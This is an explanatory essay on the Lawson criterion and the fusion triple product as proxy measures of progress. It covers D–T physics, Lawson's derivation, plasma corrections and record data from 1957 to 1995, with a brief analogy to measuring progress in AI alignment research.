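# The Lawson triple product and fusion gain factors as measures of progress, and whether AI alignment research needs a similar measure

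## What fusion power requires and what a proxy measure is

Nuclear fusion is the merging of two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass appears as energy. This process powers the Sun and other stars. Since the 1940s physicists have tried to produce controlled fusion on Earth so that its heat could drive a power plant. They have produced fusion in many machines, but no fusion plant sells electricity, so they have had to judge their progress by measures other than electricity output. The best known is the triple product of the fuel's density, its temperature, and its energy confinement time, which measures how well the fuel keeps its heat. Researchers also quote several energy gains, each a ratio of the fusion energy that comes out to the energy that goes in.

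### The deuterium–tritium reaction

Several pairs of nuclei could serve as fuel. Most of the field has settled on deuterium and tritium, D–T for short, because that pair fuses most easily. Both are forms of hydrogen. An ordinary hydrogen nucleus is a single proton; a deuterium nucleus has one neutron as well, and a tritium nucleus has two. When they fuse, they leave a helium nucleus and one spare neutron:

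D + T → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

The MeV, a million electronvolts, is the usual unit of energy for single nuclei. The 17.6 MeV from one reaction is less than three trillionths of a joule. But a gram of D–T fuel contains so many nuclei that fusing it releases as much energy as there is in about 2,400 gallons (some 9,000 litres) of oil, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Fuel*.

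The two products fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, so the neutron, with a quarter of the helium nucleus's mass, takes four-fifths of the energy. The helium nucleus, or alpha particle, is electrically charged, so as it moves through the fuel it transfers its 3.5 MeV to other charged particles as heat. The neutron has no charge, so magnetic fields don't confine it, and it mostly escapes with its 14.1 MeV. In a power plant, the neutrons would heat the structure around the fuel, and most of the electricity would come from that heat. The alphas keep the fuel itself hot, and the more they heat it, the less heating the operators have to supply from outside.

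D–T fusion has problems that no measure of the plasma captures. Deuterium is plentiful (about one hydrogen atom in every 6,500 in seawater), but tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly occurs in nature. A plant would have to breed its own by exposing lithium to the neutrons from the reaction, and researchers are still working out how to do this fast enough. The same neutrons also damage the structure that has to absorb them.

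### Why the fuel must be a hot plasma

Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, more strongly the closer they get. They fuse only if they come close enough for the nuclear force, which is strong but very short-range, to pull them together. To get that close they must move fast, which requires a high temperature. EUROfusion's *Fusion conditions*, a primer from the consortium behind much of Europe's fusion research, puts the temperature needed for D–T fusion at more than 100 million degrees. At such temperatures electrons separate from their atoms, and the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of free nuclei (ions) and electrons.

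A particle accelerator can give nuclei the speed they need to fuse without heating the fuel, but fast nuclei in a beam typically slow down through collisions much faster than they fuse. This makes it hard to get back the energy spent on the beam. In a fuel that is hot throughout, the energy stays in the plasma when nuclei collide without fusing, and they can fuse in a later collision. Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu, then at the US government's energy research agency ARPA-E, touch on this in the standard compilation of fusion results, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021).

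Physicists quote plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. Magnetic fusion experiments aim for roughly 10 to 20 keV, or 116 to 232 million degrees. That is far hotter than the centre of the Sun, because a useful reactor must produce much more power per cubic metre than the Sun does. ITER's *Fusion explained* reports a talk by Pietro Barabaschi, director-general of ITER, the large international fusion experiment under construction in southern France. He said that a cubic metre of the Sun's core gives off about as much power as a cubic metre of manure, some 250 to 300 watts. The Sun's total output is large because the Sun is so big. The protons in its core are also very unlikely to fuse with each other. If the chance of a deuterium–tritium (D–T) reaction were a target as big as the Moon, the target for two protons would be the size of a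 virus.

Ions and electrons in the same plasma can have quite different temperatures. Fusion depends on the ion temperature, which is the one used in the triple products that Wurzel and Hsu compile.

### Density and energy confinement time

Density here means the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre. A reaction needs two nuclei to meet, so at a given temperature the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the square of the density. Doubling the density quadruples the power. The plasma in a magnetic device is very thin, with around 10<sup>20</sup> nuclei per cubic metre, which EUROfusion describes as about a millionth of the density of the atmosphere.

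Energy confinement time causes more confusion than the other two. It is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which that heat leaks out. Barabaschi compared confinement to blankets on a cold night, which keep a sleeper warm by slowing the loss of body heat. He added that, unlike bedding, a fusion plasma is very turbulent, and the turbulence carries heat from the centre to the edge.

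The British company Tokamak Energy runs a compact fusion device called ST40. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), Wurzel and Hsu's update of the compilation, puts the heat in one ST40 plasma at about 24.5 kilojoules, while the plasma absorbed about 2 megawatts of heating. Dividing the heat by the heating power gives about 12 milliseconds, which is how often the machine had to replace all the plasma's heat to keep it at temperature.

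The plasma had already lasted 56 milliseconds when the 12-millisecond energy confinement time was measured, long enough for its heat to be replaced more than four times. A machine can hold a plasma for minutes and still have an energy confinement time of a fraction of a second, just as a badly insulated house can stay warm all winter if the heating stays on. Wurzel and Hsu caution that advocates of particular designs sometimes overstate their results, especially in unpublished material, by using the pulse length in place of the energy confinement time.

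### Two ways to hold the fuel

No solid container can hold a plasma at 100 million degrees, since contact with a wall would chill the plasma and damage the wall. Magnetic confinement works because plasma particles carry charge. A charged particle spirals along a strong magnetic field and drifts across it only slowly, so a field that closes on itself in a ring can keep the plasma away from the walls. The tokamak, a ring-shaped device with magnetic fields some 10,000 times stronger than the Earth's, has reached the highest triple products in magnetic fusion. In a 2021 D–T experiment, the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in England, held a plasma of about 8.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> nuclei per cubic metre at 11 keV, with an energy confinement time of 0.23 seconds. The projected values for ITER are 10<sup>20</sup> per cubic metre, 20 keV and 3.7 seconds. Much of the increase in confinement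 time comes from ITER's larger size. Barabaschi compared a tokamak to a wood-fired pizza oven, which never gets going if it is too small and puts so much power through its walls that it burns the pizza if it is too large.

Inertial confinement uses no container. The fuel is compressed so quickly that it can burn in the brief time its own inertia keeps it from flying apart. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, 192 beams enter a metal can about a centimetre long and heat its inner walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule some two millimetres across, and the recoil drives the D–T fuel inside it inward at around 400 kilometres per second. Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, reports a temperature above 10 keV at the centre at peak compression and a density of 50 to 100 grams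 per cubic centimetre, or more than 10<sup>31</sup> nuclei per cubic metre. Fusion starts in this hot spot, the alphas heat the colder and denser fuel around it, and the burn spreads outward until the fuel flies apart. In the record shot of December 2022 the burn lasted about 90 trillionths of a second.

The centre of a NIF capsule is therefore about a hundred billion times denser than ITER's plasma is meant to be, but its confinement time is about forty billion times shorter. The product of density and time is thus within a factor of ten for the two machines. The times are not strictly the same quantity, since ITER's describes how quickly heat leaks out of the plasma and NIF's describes how quickly the fuel flies apart. Wurzel and Hsu argue that they play similar roles in the energy balance, so they plot both kinds of machine on one chart.

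### Proxy measures

Almost everyone in fusion research wants a plant that makes electricity at a price people will pay. Researchers can't use that goal to guide their work, because nobody can observe whether it has been met until somebody builds the plant. Huasheng Xie, a physicist at the Chinese company ENN, begins the preface to his *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) with the old complaint that fusion "has always been 'thirty years away.'" Someone who changes the shape of a magnetic field this year needs to know much sooner than that whether the change helped.

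A proxy measure is a quantity that people track in place of the outcome they want because they cannot yet observe that outcome. Doctors, for example, can measure a patient's blood pressure today, while the strokes they want to prevent may be decades away. A proxy is useful only if people can measure it now and have good reason to think that improving it brings the outcome nearer. For fusion's triple product, that reason is unusually strong. The measure descends from a calculation in the 1950s by the British physicist John Lawson, who used the balance of energy gained and lost to work out what density, temperature and time a useful reactor would need. Laboratories can use the triple product to compare this year's plasma with last year's, and governments and investors can use it to compare a tokamak with a laser. Wurzel's interest in the subject began with a website that he built largely for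 private investors.

Wurzel and Hsu also acknowledge that the proxy leaves out a lot. They describe progress towards commercial fusion as movement along three equally important axes: energy gain, economics, and social acceptance. The last two depend on such things as the complexity of the plant, the materials, the fuel cycle, and how easily a crew can inspect and repair the machine. Wurzel and Hsu noted in 2021 that most private fusion companies had chosen designs that had so far reached lower temperatures and confinement than the leading tokamaks and lasers, because the companies expected those designs to be cheaper to build or easier for the public to accept. The companies may be wrong about that, but they had money at stake and were not treating the triple product as a ranking of who would reach the market first.

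A proxy can mislead if it tracks its target poorly, so that the triple product rises while energy gain does not. It can also mislead if it tracks energy gain well but something else, such as the supply of tritium, holds up the power plant. The fusion record is long enough to show how often each has happened, and therefore how much we can infer from a rising triple product about the progress still needed.

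AI alignment research faces a similar difficulty. It aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. A person can check a short program, or a summary of a document they have read. But as a system's work becomes harder for its overseers to judge, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. Researchers can run experiments on existing models and build small imitations of overseeing a more capable system, but nobody can yet observe success with a system that surpasses its overseers in every area. For now, researchers must measure something else and hope that it is relevant to such systems.

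If a fusion plant falls short, the meter at its grid connection will show it, but an AI system that its overseers can't understand might fail in ways they mistake for success. Researchers would then have to rely on a proxy for alignment more than they have ever relied on the triple product, and it is far from clear what could justify that proxy in the way that energy balance justifies Lawson's calculation.

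## 1955–1957: Lawson's criterion and the triple product

John Lawson trained as an engineer, worked on microwave aerials during the war, and in 1951 joined Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, to develop microwave sources. He came to fusion through sharing an office with Peter Thonemann, who led Harwell's attempts to produce fusion in a ring of hot gas. Lawson recalled in *Byl jsem ve správný čas na správném místě* (2006), a set of interviews printed in Czech, that most of the effort there went into finding a way to make fusion happen at all. As an engineer, he insisted on also asking whether the finished machine would release more energy than it consumed.

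Others had worked out parts of the answer before Lawson. In *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960*, a history that Lawson helped to finish in retirement, Hendry and Lawson (1993) describe notes from early 1947 in which Thonemann estimated both the fusion yield of a hot gas and the energy it would lose as radiation. They also quote the American weapons physicist Edward Teller, who claimed in 1958 that a group at Los Alamos had known twelve years earlier that D–T would react at a few keV. Hendry and Lawson treat this as a bid for priority and find no evidence that the group had seen the details so clearly. Lawson's own contribution was to describe any hot fuel with a few quantities, whatever machine confines it, and work out which values would make the energy budget balance. He remembered the derivation as very simple.

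Lawson set out his criteria in a Harwell report of December 1955, *Some Criteria for a Useful Thermonuclear Reactor*. Harwell had kept its high-power fusion work secret since late 1950 because a fusion device might produce enough neutrons to breed plutonium. Lawson's criteria revealed nothing about the devices, so he could publish them in January 1957, with "Power Producing" in place of "Useful" in the title. That September, at the suggestion of Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, he spoke about fusion energy at a scientific meeting in Dublin, and the press reported the talk eagerly.

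Lawson, who died in 2008, went back to particle accelerators, where he spent most of his career. He described his work as always negative, because it tended to show what would not work. He was also sure that he would not live to see fusion power, although most people at the time expected it in about twenty years.

### Alpha heating against radiation

Lawson first considered a reactor that runs steadily with no outside heating. He assumed the best case, perfect confinement, in which no heat leaks out through the edge of the plasma. Even then the plasma cools, because its electrons emit X-rays, called bremsstrahlung, when ions deflect them. To keep the plasma hot, the alpha particles from fusion must replace at least the energy that the X-rays carry away.

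Both rates are easy to write down. Let *n* be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium. Each cubic metre then contains *n*/2 of each, and the number of possible pairs goes as (*n*/2) × (*n*/2) = *n*²/4. Multiplying by the reactivity ⟨σ*v*⟩, which measures how readily a pair fuses at a given temperature, gives the number of reactions per second. Multiplying again by *E*<sub>α</sub>, the alpha's 3.5 MeV, gives the heating:

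alpha heating per cubic metre = (*n*²/4) ⟨σ*v*⟩ *E*<sub>α</sub>

Radiation also needs two particles to meet, an electron and an ion, so it too goes as the square of the density. It rises only with the square root of the temperature:

radiation per cubic metre = *C* *n*² √*T*

Here *C* is a constant, 5.34 × 10<sup>−37</sup> if the temperature is in keV and the answer in watts. When Lawson set the two equal, *n*² cancelled, which left a condition on temperature alone. Between 2 and 5 keV the D–T reactivity rises about 46-fold while √*T* rises by a factor of 1.6, so alpha heating soon overtakes radiation. With modern reaction data, Wurzel and Hsu put the crossing point at 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees. They call it the ideal ignition temperature, where ignition means that fusion products alone keep the fuel hot. An obituary, *Fusion Pioneer John Lawson Passes, Age 84* (2008), gives about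 5 keV. At 10 keV the alphas deliver more than nine times the power that the X-rays remove.

Below 4.3 keV, a plasma that lets its X-rays escape cannot keep itself hot, however dense or well confined it is. Designers of laser fusion capsules can aim to heat the centre to only about 4 keV before fusion takes over, because the cold, dense fuel around the centre is largely opaque to X-rays and keeps much of their energy from escaping.

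### The pulsed reactor and density × time

Lawson then considered the opposite case, a pulsed reactor in which all the fusion products, including the alpha particles, escape without heating the fuel. An outside source heats the fuel instantly to temperature *T* and holds it there for a time *τ*. Confinement is again perfect, so during the pulse the fuel loses energy only by radiation, which the outside source must replace.

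The energy supplied has two parts. Heating the fuel in the first place costs 3*nT* per cubic metre, because each ion and each electron carries an average energy of (3/2)*T* and there are *n* of each. Keeping it hot costs the radiated power multiplied by *τ*. Dividing the fusion energy by the sum gives what the field now calls the fuel gain, *Q*:

*Q* = (*n*²/4) ⟨σ*v*⟩ *E*<sub>F</sub> *τ* / (*C* *n*² √*T* *τ* + 3*nT*)

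*E*<sub>F</sub> is the full 17.6 MeV of the reaction. Dividing top and bottom by *n*²*τ* makes the result clearer:

*Q* = (⟨σ*v*⟩ *E*<sub>F</sub>/4) / (*C* √*T* + 3*T*/(*nτ*))

Density and time now appear only as the product *nτ*, the Lawson parameter. At a given temperature, a plasma with a tenth of the density that lasts ten times as long has the same gain.

Lawson also said how large the gain, *Q*, had to be. The energy put into the plasma comes out as heat, and fusion adds *Q* times as much. If the plant converts heat to useful energy at an efficiency of one-third, it recovers (*Q* + 1)/3 for every unit it put in, which exceeds 1 only if *Q* is above 2. In Lawson's formula, a gain of 2 needs an *nτ* of at least about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> seconds per cubic metre, and that minimum holds only near 26 keV, or 300 million degrees. Lawson remarked that these conditions were severe, but noticed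 that they could be relaxed by recovering some of the plasma's heat directly at the end of each pulse. A machine that recovered half of it would need only half the *nτ*.

### The modern form, with heat leaking out

Neither of Lawson's cases includes the energy confinement time, because he assumed that no heat leaks out. The equation laboratories use today includes this heat loss and combines alpha heating with external heating. Wurzel and Hsu present it as an extension of Lawson's pulsed case.

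Consider a plasma that runs steadily, so that the power going into each cubic metre equals the power coming out. Two sources heat it, the alphas and the outside supply. By the definition of fuel gain, the outside supply is the fusion power divided by *Q*. Radiation is one loss. The other is the leak, which by the definition of energy confinement time is the stored heat 3*nT* divided by *τ*<sub>E</sub>. So:

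(*n*²/4) ⟨σ*v*⟩ *E*<sub>α</sub> + (*n*²/4) ⟨σ*v*⟩ *E*<sub>F</sub>/*Q* = *C* *n*² √*T* + 3*nT*/*τ*<sub>E</sub>

Dividing everything by *n*² and moving the radiation to the left gives

⟨σ*v*⟩ (*E*<sub>α</sub> + *E*<sub>F</sub>/*Q*)/4 − *C* √*T* = 3*T*/(*nτ*<sub>E</sub>)

and turning this over gives the density × confinement time that a chosen gain requires:

*nτ*<sub>E</sub> = 3*T* / [⟨σ*v*⟩ (*E*<sub>α</sub> + *E*<sub>F</sub>/*Q*)/4 − *C* √*T*]

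Ignition is the limit in which outside heating falls to zero, so *Q* becomes infinite and the term *E*<sub>F</sub>/*Q* vanishes. The smallest possible *nτ*<sub>E</sub> is 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> seconds per cubic metre for ignition and 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> for a fuel gain of 1, both at about 26 keV.

A real pulse lasts for a finite time *τ* and loses heat over a confinement time *τ*<sub>E</sub>. Wurzel and Hsu show that the two times combine as *ττ*<sub>E</sub>/(*τ* + *τ*<sub>E</sub>), the rule for electrical resistors in parallel, so the shorter one dominates. If *τ*<sub>E</sub> is one second, a ten-second pulse has an effective time of 0.91 seconds and a one-second pulse has 0.5 seconds. The same equation covers both tokamaks, where *τ*<sub>E</sub> is usually shorter, and laser capsules, where *τ* is.

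### Why multiply by temperature

The last step in the algebra is trivial. Multiplying both sides by *T* gives the triple product:

*nTτ*<sub>E</sub> = 3*T*² / [⟨σ*v*⟩ (*E*<sub>α</sub> + *E*<sub>F</sub>/*Q*)/4 − *C* √*T*]

The reason for doing it is that the product *nT* is proportional to the plasma's pressure, and high pressure is hard to achieve in a magnetic device. *Lawson Criterion*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, explains that the stability of the plasma limits the pressure a given device can hold. A designer can reach that limit with a dense, cool plasma or a thin, hot one, and so needs to know which temperature produces the most fusion at a fixed pressure.

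At fixed pressure, raising the temperature means lowering the density in proportion. Fusion power goes as *n*²⟨σ*v*⟩, so it goes as ⟨σ*v*⟩/*T*². At low temperatures the reactivity climbs much faster than *T*², and extra heat pays for itself many times over. From 10 to 20 keV the reactivity rises 3.8-fold, slightly less than the fourfold rise in *T*². Above that it flattens out while *T*² keeps growing. The best compromise is near 14 keV, about 160 million degrees, and there the triple product needed for any given gain reaches its minimum:

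- a fuel gain of 1 needs 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> keV s per cubic metre;
- ignition needs 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> keV s per cubic metre.

These figures are for an ideal plasma with uniform temperature and density, containing only deuterium, tritium and their electrons. Some physicists quote pressure × confinement time instead, which is easy to convert because the pressure of such a plasma is 2*nT*. In those units ignition needs about nine atmosphere-seconds. The pressure is modest, since a car tyre holds two or three atmospheres. The difficulty is holding a gas at 160 million degrees well enough for long enough.

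Magnetic fusion experiments aim for 10 to 20 keV because the required triple product is lowest at 14 keV. The required *nτ*<sub>E</sub> is lowest at 26 keV, but a reactor at that temperature would need a higher pressure. An article on Lawson's report, printed just before his recollections in the same Czech journal, adds that confinement time tends to fall as the temperature rises.

### A worked example

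A cubic metre of D–T plasma at 14 keV with 10<sup>20</sup> nuclei, about ITER's design density, stores 3*nT* of heat, or 0.67 megajoules, since 1 keV is 1.6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> joules. The reactivity at this temperature is 2.4 × 10<sup>−22</sup> cubic metres per second, so (10<sup>40</sup>/4) × 2.4 × 10<sup>−22</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, reactions occur each second. At 17.6 MeV each, they release 1.70 megawatts. The alphas deposit 0.34 megawatts of that in the plasma, and radiation removes 0.02 megawatts.

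If the energy confinement time is one second, the leak is 0.67 megawatts, and radiation brings the total loss to 0.69. The alphas cover 0.34, so the outside supply must provide the remaining 0.36 (the figures are rounded). The fuel gain is 1.70 divided by 0.36, or 4.8. The triple product is 10<sup>20</sup> × 14 × 1 = 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a little under half the ignition value.

Gain rises faster than the triple product. With a confinement time of a third of a second, the same plasma has a gain of 1. At 1.4 seconds the gain is 10. At 2.1 seconds the alphas cover all the losses, so the plasma needs no outside heating and the gain is infinite. A 50 per cent increase in confinement time therefore takes the plasma from a gain of 10 to ignition. This happens because *Q* is fusion power divided by outside heating, which falls to zero as the alphas take over.

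The table shows the effect of changing the temperature while keeping the one-second confinement time and adjusting the density to hold the pressure constant. The triple product stays at 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> and the leak stays at 0.67 megawatts per cubic metre. All powers in the table are in megawatts per cubic metre.

| Temperature | Nuclei per cubic metre | Fusion power | Alpha heating | Radiation | Outside heating needed | Fuel gain |
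|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keV | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| 5 keV | 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 14 keV | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.70 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 4.8 |
| 50 keV | 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.48 | 0.10 | under 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.8 |

Plasmas with the same triple product can have gains that differ by a factor of almost fifty. The 2 keV plasma is below the ideal ignition temperature, so better confinement could not ignite it. At 50 keV the plasma is so thin that its nuclei rarely collide.

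The main weakness of the triple product as a measure, which Wurzel and Hsu stress, is that it determines the fuel gain of an ideal plasma only if the temperature is also known. Density and confinement time can substitute for each other in any proportion, but temperature can't substitute for either, because the reactivity also depends on it. The gain therefore depends on two numbers, temperature and *nτ*<sub>E</sub>, which *nTτ*<sub>E</sub> combines into one. Laser experiments ran into this limitation in 2021.

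This matters little between 10 and 20 keV, where the triple product needed for ignition stays within about 15 per cent of its minimum. At 5 keV it is more than five times the minimum, and at 50 keV about three and a half times. A physicist can therefore use one number to compare two tokamaks that both run at 10 to 20 keV with little error, but comparing a 2 keV plasma with a 15 keV one in this way can be badly wrong.

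### Real plasmas need more

No experiment contains a uniform, pure plasma. The centre is hotter and denser than the edge, and experimenters usually report the central values. The outer plasma fuses less than those values suggest, so the central triple product has to be higher to reach the same overall gain. Wurzel and Hsu approximate a tokamak by letting density and temperature both fall parabolically from centre to edge. With those profiles, the central triple product needed for ignition rises from 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. They regard this as a likely worst case, because in many tokamaks the hottest region shifts outwards and fills more of the volume than it would with parabolic profiles.

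Impurities raise the requirement in two ways. Helium from fusion and atoms knocked off the walls carry more charge than hydrogen, so they make the electrons radiate more. They also bring extra electrons, which add to the pressure and hold heat without fusing. Wurzel and Hsu use a cleaner and a dirtier case, matching the range that designers considered for ITER and for SPARC, a tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. In a uniform plasma at 14 keV, these impurity levels raise the ignition threshold to about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 4.3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The ignition condition for ITER in the Czech journal article also works out to 4.3 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

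The ignition threshold for a real tokamak therefore ranges upwards from about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>, depending on the plasma. Comparing a machine's central triple product with the ideal 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> overstates how close it is to ignition, perhaps by a factor of nearly two. That error is small compared with the distance experiments had to cover, and is serious only for machines close to the threshold.

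The derivation also assumes that ions and electrons share one temperature and that each has the ordinary spread of speeds in a gas. Some schemes try to keep the electrons cooler than the ions, or rely on beams of fast ions. Wurzel and Hsu leave these schemes out because analyzing them also requires tracking how quickly the ions lose energy to the electrons.

The choice of fuel affects the threshold much more than any impurity does. The same calculation for deuterium with helium-3 gives an ignition value of 5.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> at 68 keV, which is 18 times the D–T figure. Deuterium alone needs 38 times the D–T figure, even if the plasma also burns the tritium and helium-3 it produces. Protons with boron-11, a fuel that attracts companies because it produces hardly any neutrons, radiate more energy than they release in fusion at any temperature if electrons and ions are equally hot. Some recent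 measurements of the boron reaction suggest that it may be more favourable, but only on further assumptions. The energy balance leads almost directly to the choice of D–T, despite tritium's scarcity and the damage the neutrons do.

### From density × time to the triple product

Lawson's 1955 report gave temperature and density × time as two separate conditions rather than combining them into the triple product, and for many years the field quoted them that way. The earliest uses of the triple product that Wurzel and Hsu cite are by the physicist J. R. McNally Jr., in a paper for a nuclear data conference in Paris in March 1973 and in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* in 1977. The idea dates from 1973 at the latest, but multiplying by temperature is such an easy step that somebody may well have done it earlier without publishing it.

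The new measure spread slowly. *Tokamak Reactors for Break-even* (Knoepfel, 1977) reported on a 1976 course in Sicily about the next generation of tokamaks. The course's conditions for feasibility were still separate minimums for *nτ*<sub>E</sub>, ion temperature and purity. In February 1984 Physics Today, the main news magazine of American physics, used the older terms to announce a milestone in *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984). The article's threshold was 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> seconds per cubic centimetre, or 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> seconds per cubic metre, which is the value Lawson's pulsed formula gives for a gain of 2.

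That headline shows why the measure needed to include temperature. The magazine correctly introduced the threshold as one that applies at any temperature, since no D–T plasma can meet Lawson's criterion with a lower *nτ*<sub>E</sub>. But a laboratory could pass the threshold with a dense, cool plasma that was nowhere near useful. In the modern formula, a plasma with an *nτ*<sub>E</sub> of 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> has a fuel gain of about 3 at 26 keV and about one-hundredth at 2 keV. When Lawson died, 24 years after the announcement, the notice of his death said that no experiment had yet reached the required product at the required temperature.

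The triple product closes most of that loophole because a cool plasma scores lower on it, but the 2 keV row of the table shows that some of the loophole remains. Physicists have kept adjusting the measure for similar reasons. The Sheffield parameter, from 1985, is in effect a triple product that also accounts for how much pressure a device holds for a given magnetic field, since strong fields are expensive and hard to engineer. The triple product has nevertheless remained the usual figure for magnetic devices in later reviews of fusion.

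"The Lawson criterion" now usually means the ignition condition with heat leakage included, which Lawson did not derive, and many people also use it for the triple product. Dooley (2013), in *Lawson's magic formula*, an article for ITER's newsletter, credits him with showing that fusion depends on temperature, density and confinement time. That is fair as long as "confinement time" means the length of his pulse.

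### A threshold before the machines

Lawson derived his criterion from conservation of energy, the formula for radiation from a hot gas, and the rate at which deuterium and tritium fuse, which physicists could work out from accelerator measurements. None of these required a successful fusion experiment, so he could calculate the target while the best laboratory plasmas still fell short of it by a factor of around a million.

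The threshold was calculated independently of the experiments, so no laboratory could lower it by building a different machine or choosing an easier test. Better data on reaction rates could move it slightly, and impurities and plasma profiles could raise it, but these corrections can be calculated from the same power balance. A group that improved its triple product at reactor temperatures could therefore say how far it still had to go as well as how far it had come, whereas a rising curve with no threshold would show only the progress made.

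Lawson's balance gives the confinement time a reactor needs, which measures how slowly heat must leak from the plasma, but it does not show how to slow the leak. He deliberately made no assumption about what would hold the plasma. In 1957 no machine could keep a plasma hot for even a hundredth of a second, and the reasons heat escaped so quickly were largely unknown.

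## 1957–1995: how the triple product rose nearly a million-fold

In the year Lawson published his criteria, his own laboratory, Harwell, was running ZETA, a large ring-shaped machine. ZETA was a pinch, which drives a current through the plasma so that the current's magnetic field squeezes the plasma inward. Wurzel and Hsu put ZETA's ion temperature at 0.09 keV, about a million degrees, and its energy confinement time at a tenth of a millisecond. Its triple product was 9.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> keV s per cubic metre, about three million times too low for ignition even in an ideal plasma. The British announced that ZETA had achieved fusion, then withdrew the claim a few months later. According to the Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a few stray fast particles had made the plasma look much hotter than it was.

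By 1995 the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton had reached 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, about 880,000 times ZETA's value. The table shows some of the records in between, from Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 compilation. ZETA is the only machine in the table that is not a tokamak.

| Year | Machine | Ion temperature (keV) | Nuclei per cubic metre | Energy confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) |
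|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 0.09 | 1.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.3 | 2.25 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 1976 | PLT, Princeton | 1.54 | 5.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 1978 | Alcator A, MIT | 0.8 | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
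| 1991 | JET, England | 18.6 | 4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 43 | 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

The compilation's data table dates the TFTR shot to 17 February 1995, although a passage in the same paper gives the year as 1996. The table is more reliable because Wurzel and Hsu got the exact dates of TFTR's shots from the physicist Rich Hawryluk.

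### How a shot becomes a number

The triple product is calculated from separate measurements of a plasma that varies in space and time. Wurzel and Hsu require all three factors to come from one shot, or from several shots that reproduce each other well, so a laboratory can't combine the hottest plasma of one day with the densest of another. They use the temperature and density at the centre. Where the publications allow it, they take the values at a single moment in a steady stretch of the pulse that lasts longer than the energy confinement time.

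Many publications omit some of the values needed, and Wurzel and Hsu fill the gaps with stated assumptions. If a tokamak team published only averages over the whole plasma, Wurzel and Hsu estimate the central values by multiplying the temperature by 2 and the density by 1.5, which makes the triple product three times as large. If a team measured only the electrons, they assume the ions had the same density. They also assume the ions had the same temperature, but only if the plasma lasted long enough for the two to equalize.

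The T-3 entry shows how much these choices matter. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that T-3 and a sister machine had reached 10 million degrees, with confinement times of up to 20 milliseconds. Western physicists suspected a mistaken claim like ZETA's. The Soviets invited a British team to bring its new laser thermometer, and in 1969 the team confirmed the result. But the 10 million degrees corresponds to the electron temperature, which the compilation lists as 1.05 keV. The ions, which do the fusing, were at 0.3 keV. The compilation also gives T-3 a confinement time of only 3 milliseconds. Even so, T-3's triple product was 200 times that of Princeton's Model C, the leading American stellarator, a rival design that shapes its magnetic field with external coils alone. Princeton converted Model C into a tokamak in 1970, and by 1972, 17 tokamaks were under construction outside the Soviet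 Union.

Older values can also change between editions. For Princeton's ST tokamak in 1971, Wurzel and Hsu listed 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> in their first compilation and 6.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> in their second, which used a different shot. Alcator C's value fell by a quarter. A sevenfold revision would matter a lot if two machines were competing for a record, but it hardly shows on a chart that spans a factor of a million.

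### The doubling time and Moore's law

The triple product rose about 39,000-fold in the 26 years from T-3 to TFTR. That is about 15.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years.

That is faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and fusion researchers have often compared the two. A 2022 article in Physics Magazine, published by the American Physical Society, noted that chips held nearly a million times more transistors than 50 years earlier, and claimed that the triple product had "grown just as fast" on a similar timeline. In December 2022 Alex Zylstra, a physicist at the laboratory that runs NIF, called the progress of laser fusion "the Moore's Law of fusion" in Axios' *The long road to a fusion-powered future*.

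The comparison depends heavily on which years one picks:

| Period | Rise | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1969, ZETA to T-3 | 23-fold | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1969–1978, T-3 to Alcator A | 1,200-fold | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| 1978–1995, Alcator A to TFTR | 33-fold | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 1969–1995, T-3 to TFTR | 39,000-fold | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| 1957–1995, ZETA to TFTR | 880,000-fold | 19.7 | 1.9 |

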